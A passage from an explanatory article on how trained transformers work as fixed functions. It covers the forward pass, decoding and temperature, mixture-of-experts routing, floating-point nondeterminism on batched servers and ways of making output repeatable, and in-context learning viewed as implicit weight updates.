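# Trained transformers as fixed functions, and the limits of explaining them

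## What is fixed once a transformer has been trained?

A transformer is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), working mostly at Google, introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need* as a better way to translate between languages. The original design had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation piece by piece. Most later language models keep only the decoder, which is trained on the simpler task of predicting how a text continues. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) name the transformer as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of such models.

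When training stops, the developer saves the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that do not change when the model answers questions. Together with the short program that runs the model, the weights define a mathematical function. Its input is a text, and its output is a list of probabilities, one for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The same text gives the same list each time, apart from small rounding and server effects. Much of a chatbot's apparent spontaneity comes from a step outside the function, where software draws one token at random from the list.

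"Fixed" here describes one saved set of weights, not a product name. A company can release a new model under an existing name, and the new model is a different function.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the computation from input tokens to next-token scores. Phuong and Hutter (2022) wrote it out as exact pseudocode in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*. They had found that papers in the field described models with diagrams and prose but hardly ever gave a complete algorithm. The steps below follow their version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Newer models differ in the details.

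A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. Phuong and Hutter use the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Splitting it into characters gives 36 units, and character sequences get very long. Splitting it into words gives seven, but this requires a huge vocabulary, and the model cannot handle words outside it. Current tokenizers use a vocabulary of common word pieces, such as "ing" and "pre", plus single characters, which can spell everything else. Each token in the vocabulary has a number, so the text becomes a list of integers.

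Each integer picks out one column of the embedding matrix, a large table of weights. The column is a vector (a list of numbers), and it is the same wherever that token occurs. The program adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the text, so that word order can affect the result. In the 2017 model these vectors had 512 entries. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that in large models they can have tens of thousands.

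This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020), and every layer adds to it twice. With h for the vectors at all positions, one layer computes:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

A rescaling step, layer normalisation, comes before each of the two operations. Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added only by adding its negative. This additive structure makes it possible to split the computation into parts.

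An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. Three weight matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at every position up to and including its own, and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax, defined below, turns these scores into shares that sum to one, and the head averages the values, weighted by these shares. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, work through an example with the three tokens "refund order please". At the last position the dot products are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2, which become shares of about 31, 44 and 25 per cent, so the vector at "please" takes in more from "order" than from "please" itself. Later positions get a score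 of minus infinity, and therefore a share of zero, so no position can draw on text that comes after it. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the 2017 model. Another weight matrix for each head converts its average back to the width of the stream, and the layer adds up the results.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that lengthens it, from 512 entries to 2,048 in the 2017 model, then applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, then multiplies by a second matrix that restores the original length. The non-linear function in the 2017 model replaced negative numbers with zero. Without a non-linear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and lengthening the vector would achieve nothing.

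After the last layer the program takes the vector at the final position, normalises it once more, and compares it with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison is a dot product and yields one raw score. These scores are the logits. Softmax converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))]

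where z(i) is the logit of token i and K is the size of the vocabulary.

The numbers in a trained transformer's matrices are called weights, and they stay the same for every input. The vectors that pass through the matrices consist of activations, which the program computes afresh for each input. In an encoder layer with the 2017 dimensions, the attention matrices hold about 1.05 million weights and the two MLP matrices about 2.1 million. Ten tokens of input give a residual stream of 5,120 activations at that layer, and a different ten tokens give different values. When a model adapts to what a user has told it earlier in a conversation, only the activations change.

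### The function, the choice of a token, and the loop

The whole sequence of steps can now go into one line. Let V be the vocabulary, L the longest input that the model accepts, and θ the full set of weights. Then

f(θ): token sequences of length 1 to L → probability distributions over V

Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode returns a distribution for every position at once, and the one at position t predicts token t+1 from the tokens up to t. Training uses all of these distributions, while generating text needs only the last. No step in the function involves chance, though training often does. Vaswani and colleagues, for example, used dropout, which sets a random tenth of certain activations to zero at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Hydari and Iqbal point out that standard practice is to switch dropout off once the model is in use.

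People often confuse the function with two pieces of software around it. A decoding rule takes the distribution and returns a single token. A loop appends that token to the input and runs the function again. When someone says "the model gave a different answer this time", the difference usually comes from the decoding rule.

Suppose a toy model's vocabulary consists of *red*, *green* and *blue*, and that for the input "blue red" the forward pass ends in the logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e to each of these powers, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 11.11. The function's final output is therefore a probability of about 0.67 for *red*, 0.24 for *green* and 0.09 for *blue*. Only the gaps between logits matter, so 102, 101 and 100 would have given the same probabilities. Every token in the vocabulary gets a probability above zero, however absurd it is in context,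 because e raised to any power is positive.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Here that is *red*, on every run.

Sampling picks one of the three tokens at random, according to their probabilities. The probabilities divide a line from 0 to 1 into three stretches, with *red* covering 0 to 0.67, *green* 0.67 to 0.91, and *blue* the rest. A random number generator produces a number between 0 and 1, and the sampler picks the token whose stretch contains it. If the number is 0.80, the token is *green*. Over many draws, *green* comes up about a quarter of the time.

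The random number itself normally comes from a deterministic algorithm, which computes a long, irregular-looking stream of numbers from a starting value called the seed. With the same seed, the first number is 0.80 again, so the token is *green* again. Hydari and Iqbal extend the point to whole texts by induction. If two copies of a model have the same weights, the same input and generators in the same state, and their forward passes agree exactly, they compute the same distribution, draw the same number and pick the same token. They then start the next step with the same input and with generators in the same state. Readers can check this with the tutorial's script, which runs two copies of GPT-2 in this way on an ordinary processor.

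Users of these systems meet the decoding rule mostly as a setting called temperature, a number T by which the software divides every logit before it applies softmax. For the toy logits, rounded to two places:

| Temperature | *red* | *green* | *blue* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Lowering the temperature T makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn, while raising it makes the probabilities more even. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Setting T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software that offers this setting usually decodes greedily instead. Other common settings limit which tokens can be drawn: top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. None of these settings changes the weights or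 the logits for a given input.

The draw gave *green*, so the next input is "blue red green", and the forward pass runs again with the same weights but new activations and new logits. This repeats until the decoding rule picks a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 runs of the function. Practical systems store the keys and values of earlier positions between runs, but only to save time, since recomputing them would give the same numbers. Each run affects the next only by adding one token to the text, but this is enough that a small chance difference can grow. Had the generator supplied 0.60 instead of 0.80, the token would have been *red*, the next input would have been "blue red red", and everything afterwards would have followed from a different text.

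So-called reasoning models, which produce a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer, use the same loop. A standard forward pass applies the same layers in the same order to any input. Hydari and Iqbal stress this because talk of "reasoning paths" suggests that the network tries out several lines of thought internally and picks one. Some products generate several candidate answers and compare them, but they do the comparing outside the function and call it in the usual way to generate each candidate.

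### Why nobody can simply list what the function does

With a finite vocabulary and a limit on length, the function has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle it is a lookup table with one row per input. For the toy model, with a limit of four tokens, the table has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 rows. It would fit on a few sheets of paper, and anyone who had it could predict every output distribution without running the model.

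Checking every possible input is infeasible at realistic vocabulary sizes, even when the inputs are short. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, possible inputs of ten tokens. A machine that checked a trillion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^27 years. For twenty tokens, the length of a short sentence, Hydari and Iqbal calculate about 9.5 × 10^93 inputs. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) lists an input limit of 256,000 tokens for that model. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, the number of possible inputs of that length would have more than 1.2 million digits.

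Nearly all of these inputs are gibberish that no one will ever type, but even the sensible paragraphs are far too numerous to list. However many prompts a developer tests, they cover only a tiny fraction of the table, and any claim about the remaining rows is an inference. The weights can be thought of as an extremely compressed version of the table, in which billions of numbers stand in for more rows than anyone could write down. To learn what the model does in general, a person has to find structure in those numbers or in the activations they produce.

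### Models that use only part of their weights

In the design described so far, every layer puts every token through all of its matrices. Many recent large models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, rather than one. A small set of extra weights, the router, scores the experts for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token's vector, and the layer adds a weighted sum of their outputs to the residual stream. This lets the model store many more weights than it has to compute with for any one token.

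Mistral AI released Mistral Small 4 in March 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it. For each token, the model uses four of its 128 experts and 6 billion of its 119 billion weights, or 8 billion including the embedding and output layers. The larger and slightly older Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion weights, with 41 billion active, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). Both models use roughly one weight in twenty for any given token.

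A transformer that routes each token to a few of its experts is still a fixed function, because the router's weights are as fixed as all the others, and the same vector arriving at the router gets the same scores. With 128 experts, there are 10,668,000 ways to pick four, and the model makes such a choice repeatedly as a token moves through the layers. Hydari and Iqbal call the choice "a routing decision, not a coin flip", though they add that the way a busy server groups its requests can interfere with the routing in practice. Routing mainly adds to the work of explaining the model, since an account of how it handles one token may involve experts that play no part in how it handles the next.

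### What people chose and what training found

People chose the architecture, including the number of layers and heads, the width of the residual stream and the order of operations. They also chose the tokenizer, the training texts and the training objective. Some of these decisions mattered less than others. Vaswani and colleagues built their position vectors from fixed sine and cosine curves, then tried learned vectors instead and got nearly identical results.

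The objective itself is short. In Phuong and Hutter's version, the procedure runs the model on a training text, looks up the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm of each, and adds these up. The total is the loss. If the toy model's next token was really *red*, that position contributes 0.41 to the loss, and if it was *blue*, 2.41. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which shows for every weight at once how a small change would raise or lower the loss, and the procedure moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

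θ ← θ − η ∇loss(θ)

Here η is the size of the step. Training then repeats the step on the next text. The smaller of the two main models in the 2017 paper went through 100,000 similar steps (with a refined update rule and many sentences per step) in twelve hours on eight graphics processors. Developers now usually add further rounds of training to turn a predictor of text into an assistant. Those rounds also change the weights, and then they end. Phuong and Hutter's separate algorithm for using a trained model takes θ as an input and never assigns it a new value.

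Barez and colleagues write that people specify "how models learn, but not what they learn". The training objective contains no rules of grammar or arithmetic, and it does not specify the capital of France. If a model can handle these things, it is because weights that handle them gave a lower loss, and training reached those weights in small steps. When Vaswani and colleagues examined the attention weights in their own model, they found that different heads had clearly learned different tasks. Many heads seemed to follow the syntax of the sentence, although the designers had not assigned a task to any of them.

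The two contributions are very unequal in size. Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode for a GPT-style model, including training and text generation, is less than 50 lines long, and a patient reader can follow every line. Mistral Small 4 adds refinements to that algorithm, but its 119 billion weights were produced by the same sort of repeated adjustment, and no engineer chose any of them individually or documented its purpose.

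## Does the same input always give the same output?

In exact arithmetic, a trained transformer always gives the same output for the same input, so greedy decoding should produce the same text from a given prompt every time. On real servers, it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, writing 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

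All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Later splits produced the rest of the 80 versions.

### Why the order of an addition matters

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. This format covers both very small and very large values, but the computer often has to round the result of an addition. With three significant digits, 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250, because the exact answer, 1253.4, needs five.

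Rounding makes the order of the additions matter. In the programming language Python, where 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that the result has no digits left to store it, so the 0.1 is lost. In the second line, the two huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Floating-point addition, unlike addition of real numbers, is not associative, meaning that the grouping can change the total.

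Many language models make this worse by running in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, compared with about seven in the 32-bit format FP32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Starting from 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half of the gap. FP32 gives the same answer in both orders here, but not always.

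A transformer computes many sums. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum, often of thousands of terms, and attention and normalisation also involve sums.

### From a busy server to a different sentence

A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same rounded total, so rounding can make the result vary only if the order changes.

Thinking Machines points out that the operations in an ordinary forward pass on a graphics processor, or GPU, combine their partial sums in a set order. A short script in its post multiplies the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and gets identical bits every time. This contradicts a common explanation for why outputs vary, which is that a GPU's many cores work at once and each adds its share to a running total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which core is fastest.

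The order of addition changes because of other people's requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, since GPUs are most efficient on large matrices, and the batch size depends on traffic. Kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, use different strategies for different batch sizes. Suppose a kernel has to add up 100 numbers for each request. With 500 requests, there are enough sums for every core to add whole ones from start to finish. With a single request, that method would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel gives 20 numbers to each of five cores and then adds the five subtotals. The two methods give the same result in exact arithmetic, but they round at different points.

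These tiny differences pass through the layers and reach the logits. Usually the text stays the same because the top token leads by a wide margin, but when two tokens are nearly tied, their ranking can flip. Yuan and colleagues show the probabilities of the top tokens at the point where two answers to the same question diverge. In one answer, *know* led *have* by 49.75 per cent to 43.91, and in the other, *have* led by 46.65 to 46.64. The logarithm of each ratio gives the gap between the two logits, which was about 0.125 in the first answer and almost zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step in one of them was enough to account for the change.

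One flipped token can change the tokens after it, because it becomes part of the next input. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through the 8-billion-weight model Llama 3.1, first one at a time and then on a server that batched them. The two replies to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs mismatched again almost at once. Comparing replies token by token exaggerates the change in meaning, because one inserted word shifts the position of everything after it.

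Fixing the random seed does not guarantee the same output at temperatures above zero, because the probabilities themselves can vary. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured them for four models on several NVIDIA processors and one from Huawei. They found noticeable variation in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much less near 0 or 1, with similar results for all the models. One reason is that, under the softmax formula, if rounding changes a token's logit by a small amount δ, its probability p changes by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ when p is 0.5 but only 0.01δ when p is 0.99. If the random number used for sampling falls close to the border between two tokens, a small shift in that border can change which token is chosen, even with the same seed.

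### How far a test score can move

Yuan and colleagues measured what this does to benchmark results. They took four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, two of which write out long reasoning before they answer, and ran them on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Each model used greedy decoding in twelve settings: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The researchers repeated the whole exercise in BF16, in FP32 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with slightly more precision than BF16. For AIME'24, a set of difficult competition problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve settings was as follows, in percentage points:

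| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.33 points, so the alarming standard deviation of 9.15 points corresponds to fewer than three problems. On the larger MATH500 set, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16. More than 90 per cent of its MATH500 answers still differed somewhere between settings, which suggests that most of the changed texts reached the same result. Small errors have more chances to matter in long answers. On AIME'24, the length of this model's answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens.

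FP32 does not guarantee identical text either. On MATH500, 2.2 per cent of answers still diverged, and accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. FP32 also doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. It uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged.

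Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes in summation order to the scheduling of parallel threads, an explanation that Thinking Machines rejects. Their measurements are valid either way because they deliberately varied the batch size and hardware. A gain of a few points on a small benchmark, measured in one greedy run, may therefore come from the server rather than the model. They recommend several sampled runs with error bars, or FP32 for a single greedy run.

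### When other requests affect the choice of expert

In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. If two experts have almost equal router scores, a rounding difference can also change which one the router selects, so the token passes through different weights.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IsoMoE*, studied this on computers where some experts run on the GPU and the rest on the CPU, which rounds differently. When they moved the experts of 12 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B from the CPU to the GPU, only 5 of the model's 56 outputs on mathematics problems stayed the same. Restarting the program with the same placement reproduced all 56, so the differences were not due to chance. In another test, an idle program that occupied some GPU memory at start-up changed the placement, and only 3 of 16 answers were unchanged within their first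 2,048 tokens.

Gu and colleagues added rounding-sized differences to 87 experts in each layer to measure how often routing changes. The router then selected a different expert in 15.8 per cent of its decisions, mostly where scores were almost equal. Running the router in FP32 lowered this only to 13.5 per cent, presumably because the vectors reaching it had already changed.

Some designs depend more strongly on other requests, for a reason unrelated to rounding. They cap the number of tokens that each expert can take from a batch, and tokens that arrive at a full expert skip it or go elsewhere. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that which experts process one person's token can then depend on what other people have sent. More precise arithmetic would not remove this dependence, because the other tokens are part of the calculation.

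Without such a cap, the router's scores for a token depend only on that token's own vector, so a mixture-of-experts model's output can be as independent of the other inputs in the batch as any other model's. *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for the popular open-source serving program vLLM, lists several mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, among those its developers have checked for outputs that do not change with the batch.

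### Ways to make the output repeatable

Batch invariance means that a request's result does not depend on which or how many other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines achieved it by rewriting the kernels for the three operations that involve sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that each adds its numbers in the same order at every batch size. Attention was the hardest because a long text requires a long sum that has to be split among the GPU's cores. In a standard kernel, the number of parts depends on how busy the GPU is, so the sum for a 1,000-token text might be split into four parts of 250. The batch-invariant kernel always splits it into three blocks of 256 and one of 232.

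With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. The company measured the slowdown in a separate test, in which the smaller model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens on one GPU. This took 26 seconds by default, 55 seconds in the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The researchers had done little to optimise the code, so faster times may be possible.

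Gond and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, measured the slowdown in SGLang, a serving program that had adopted the same approach. Its deterministic mode processed 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second across their workloads. The mode applies to a whole batch, so when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, their combined speed fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

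Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens with the usual fast kernels and checks them afterwards. Most kernels add numbers in a different order only when the shape of their input changes. LLM-42 therefore runs recent tokens through the model again in groups of a fixed size, padding any group that is too small, so this second pass gives the same answer on every run. Tokens that match go to the user. At the first mismatch, the system keeps the token from the second pass, discards everything after it and resumes from there. It also replaces the keys and values stored during the fast pass, since small errors in them could affect later tokens. In the worst workload, it recomputed 10.97 per cent of tokens. LLM-42 checks only requests that ask for repeatable output. In the test with 11 requests, it produced 911 tokens per second.

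Besides varying the batch size, a server may read a long prompt in chunks of different sizes, or reuse keys and values that it stored for an earlier request with the same opening. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition of determinism that covers all these variations. A system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and sampler state, run on the same model, software and hardware, produce logits that agree bit for bit at every output position both requests reach, whatever else the server has been doing.

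By this standard, the existing deterministic modes succeed for some models and fail for others. Qin and colleagues tested two versions of vLLM's deterministic mode and two of SGLang's. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, three of the four passed every comparison. On Google's Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every category, and neither version of vLLM's mode matched in any of the 90 comparisons that varied the size of the prompt chunks. A mismatch can be a difference of only one final bit, and they did not check whether the text would have changed.

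Qin and colleagues built Vosti, an engine that fixes the choice of kernels in advance and comes with a machine-checked proof. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, for 14,000 lines of engine code, and assumes that the compiler and processor work correctly. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It runs on a single GPU and does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models. In a simulated workload of long agent sessions, it was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the ordinary modes of both programs.

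All of these systems still tie the result to one kind of machine. Integer arithmetic can remove that restriction, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in memory. In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, Karim (2026) converts a model's weights to integers with a shared scale and runs the whole forward pass without fractions, using lookup tables for functions such as the exponential. A small Qwen model produced the same bits on Apple and AMD processors. GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion weights, gave the same answer across three networked machines as on one, although a seven-token reply took more than ten minutes, including set-up.

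The conversion to integers slightly changes the function. The integer and floating-point versions of the Qwen model had the same top token at 509 of the 512 positions tested, and the other three were near-ties. Karim's system is also not batch-invariant, because it sets the scale of the activations from the largest value present, which can change with what else is in the batch. Karim reports that another project, N. Barry's detllm, avoids this for a model with 0.6 billion weights. Karim's paper is a preprint from a company that sells related services, and it does not yet include everything an outsider would need to repeat the results.

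The approaches therefore solve different halves of the problem:

| Approach | Same output however busy the server is? | Same output on different hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 arithmetic | Usually | Usually |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes for some models | Not guaranteed |
| LLM-42 | Yes, for requests that ask for it | Not guaranteed |
| Vosti | Yes, on one GPU | Not guaranteed |
| Karim's integer engine | Not guaranteed | Yes, on the machines tested |

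A customer who wants to check a provider's work usually has different hardware and cannot expect an exact match. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, uses a statistical comparison instead. The customer runs the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed. More than 98 per cent of tokens match. For each of the others, the method measures how far the provider's token scored below the trusted copy's choice. Rounding differences alone produce small gaps, whereas a different model or a faulty sampler produces more mismatches and larger gaps. With 300 tokens, the method could tell almost perfectly whether a provider had compressed the model's weights to four bits.

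### Which function an explanation describes

A mathematician, a programmer and a server engineer could all call a trained transformer a function and have different functions in mind.

The ideal function f(x) takes a text x and applies the saved weights in real-number arithmetic, without rounding. Nobody can compute it exactly, since softmax alone involves numbers with infinitely many digits, but it is well defined and its output depends only on x.

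An implementation is a function g(x, c), where c stands for everything that affects the rounding: the processor, the software, the number format, and usually the batch size. When c is fixed, g gives the same output for the same text. Batch-invariant kernels remove the batch size from c, but they do not bring g any closer to f, because they only make the rounding errors consistent. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that returned only zeros would count as deterministic.

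The server as a whole is also a function, but its input consists of everyone's requests, their timing and whatever the server has stored from earlier requests. Thinking Machines observes that a server returns exactly the same outputs when it processes exactly the same requests. Each user supplies only a small part of the input and cannot see the rest, so the replies look random even with greedy decoding, when the system draws no random numbers.

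Researchers studying a model's internals usually move between the first two. Derivations such as those of Elhage and colleagues describe f because they use ordinary algebra, while experiments describe g for one value of c because they record activations on one machine. That value is rarely the one on the company's servers. Researchers normally mean their conclusions to hold for every sound implementation, which is reasonable if the effect is large compared with rounding. If switching off an attention head lowers a token's logit by 3, a rounding error of 0.1 doesn't change the conclusion. If the effect were only 0.1 in BF16, researchers would need to check it in FP32.

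When two options are nearly tied, an explanation of the model may not account for which one is chosen. An account of Qwen3-235B's internals might explain why "Queens" and "New York City" were both strong candidates after "1918, in", but it could not explain why eight particular replies out of 1,000 contained the second one, because the cause was the state of the server. An explanation that names the experts behind an answer may also fail on another machine if the router's scores were close.

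A researcher who wants to study an odd decision 8,000 tokens into a reply may never reproduce it by rerunning the prompt. If the full text was saved, the researcher can feed it back into the model and recompute the probabilities at every position to within rounding error, because each position then follows the same tokens as in the original run. Token-DiFR also relies on this.

Small differences between implementations can also affect the weights that training produces. In reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model using rewards for its own outputs, developers often generate the text with one program and compute the weight updates with another. When Thinking Machines trained a model with 8 billion weights this way, the reward collapsed partway through. Training ran smoothly when the two programs' results matched bit for bit, and also when the researchers applied a standard statistical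 correction for the mismatch.

Mixture-of-experts models with capacity limits are the only case here in which f itself depends on more than the user's text. Its input must include the other tokens in the batch, so a complete explanation of a single reply would require knowing what other users sent to the server at the same time.

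## How can a fixed function adapt within a conversation?

A chatbot can use a name that the user mentioned forty messages earlier. After a few examples of an invented code, it can often decode a new word. Its weights stay the same throughout, so it seems to learn without having anywhere to store what it learns.

A fixed function can adapt within a conversation because its input changes from one reply to the next. For every reply, the software joins the developer's instructions, all the earlier turns and the new message into one sequence of tokens, which it sends to the model as input.

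Multiplication works similarly. The function m(x, y) = xy never changes, but holding x at 3 gives a function that triples y, and holding x at 5 gives one that multiplies y by 5. We can likewise think of a language model as f(C, q), where q is the latest message and C is the context, meaning all the text before it. Each context gives a different function of q. In a new conversation, C starts out empty, so it no longer contains the name.

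In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. How models do it is still partly unknown.

### The key-value cache

During a conversation, the closest thing the model has to an internal memory is the key-value cache, where the software stores the keys and values from earlier positions. Adding a token at the end doesn't change these keys and values, because no position uses later text, so the software can reuse them. On the next run, it processes only the new token and compares that token's query with the stored keys.

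Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the reply has 500. Without a cache, each of the 500 runs would start again from the first token, and together they would process 624,750 positions, compared with 1,499 with a cache.

The cache consists of activations and can be very large. Even a small decoder with six layers and vectors of 512 entries would store 6,144 numbers per token. But the weights and the tokens so far completely determine the cache's contents, so a server that deletes the cache can rebuild it from the text.

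### Context as a temporary change to the weights

The same computation can also be described by removing the context from the input and changing the weights instead. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) derive this description in *Learning without training* by comparing a layer's computation with and without the context.

Earlier tokens can affect the current position only through attention. Let a be the vector that reaches the MLP when the model processes the current token alone, and a + d the vector when the context comes before it. The first matrix of the MLP is W. With the context, it produces

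W(a + d) = Wa + Wd

To get the same result from a alone, W needs an added matrix M for which Ma = Wd. This one works:

M = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and |a|² is the sum of its squared entries, which equals aᵀa. Multiplying M by a gives (Wd)(aᵀa)/|a|², which is Wd. Therefore

(W + M)a = W(a + d)

provided that a is not zero. For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 0), and let a = (1, 1) and d = (2, 0). With the context, W receives (3, 1) and returns (5, 9). Since Wd = (2, 6) and |a|² = 2, M has the rows (1, 1) and (3, 3), and W + M has the rows (2, 3) and (6, 3). Applied to (1, 1), the new matrix also returns (5, 9).

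Many other matrices would have the same effect, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. A real layer needs a second correction because the residual stream also carries d past the MLP, so they add d to the layer's final bias, a vector of weights that the MLP adds to its output. Repeating the procedure layer by layer absorbs the context into the whole model. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression problems, the two versions agreed to about one part in a million.

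Many recent models have no such bias. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found corrections that work for these models too, including mixture-of-experts designs. They tested the result on Google's Gemma 3 with a prompt asking for a one-sentence Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. In 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model without the prompt produced the same token at every step as the original model with it. In the coarser BF16 format, the first version of the method matched 87.5 per cent of tokens, and a more stable version matched them all.

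Because the identity is exact, a context can be rewritten as a temporary change to the weights, except in special cases such as a = 0. Both a and d depend on the current token, so the change applies only to that token, and Goldwaser and colleagues had to compute new patches for every token the model generated.

The identity does not show that the model fine-tunes itself on the prompt. Calculating M requires d, and finding d requires running the model with the context first. An ordinary forward pass never computes M, and Dherin and colleagues make this clear by calling the update "implicit". The identity also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model, which learns nothing useful from examples, so the existence of an equivalent weight change is not evidence of learning.

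Dherin and colleagues also express the successive changes, one per context token, as steps of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. They concede that this form follows from algebra, since any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss. Their experiment is better evidence. They gave a small transformer regression examples in its prompt, and separately fine-tuned its MLP weights on the same examples. The error fell similarly in both cases, and the implicit and real weight changes pointed in similar directions. This suggests that the implicit changes can be useful, at least in a model trained to do regression from examples. Goldwaser and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, state that their equivalence does not imply a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

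### Is in-context learning gradient descent?

A stronger claim is that the forward pass performs gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) argues for this using linear regression. The prompt contains N pairs of inputs and answers, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), followed by a new input x whose answer the model must predict.

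An ordinary regression program could start with all its weights at zero and take one gradient step of size η on the squared error. Its prediction for x would then be

(η/N) × [y₁(x₁·x) + … + y_N(x_N·x)]

An attention head without softmax computes a sum of the same form. It multiplies each value by the dot product of the query and the corresponding key, then adds the results. If the query is x, the keys are the example inputs and the values are the example answers, one attention layer performs one step of gradient descent. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and η = 0.4, the formula gives 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6, which is correct if the rule is to double the input.

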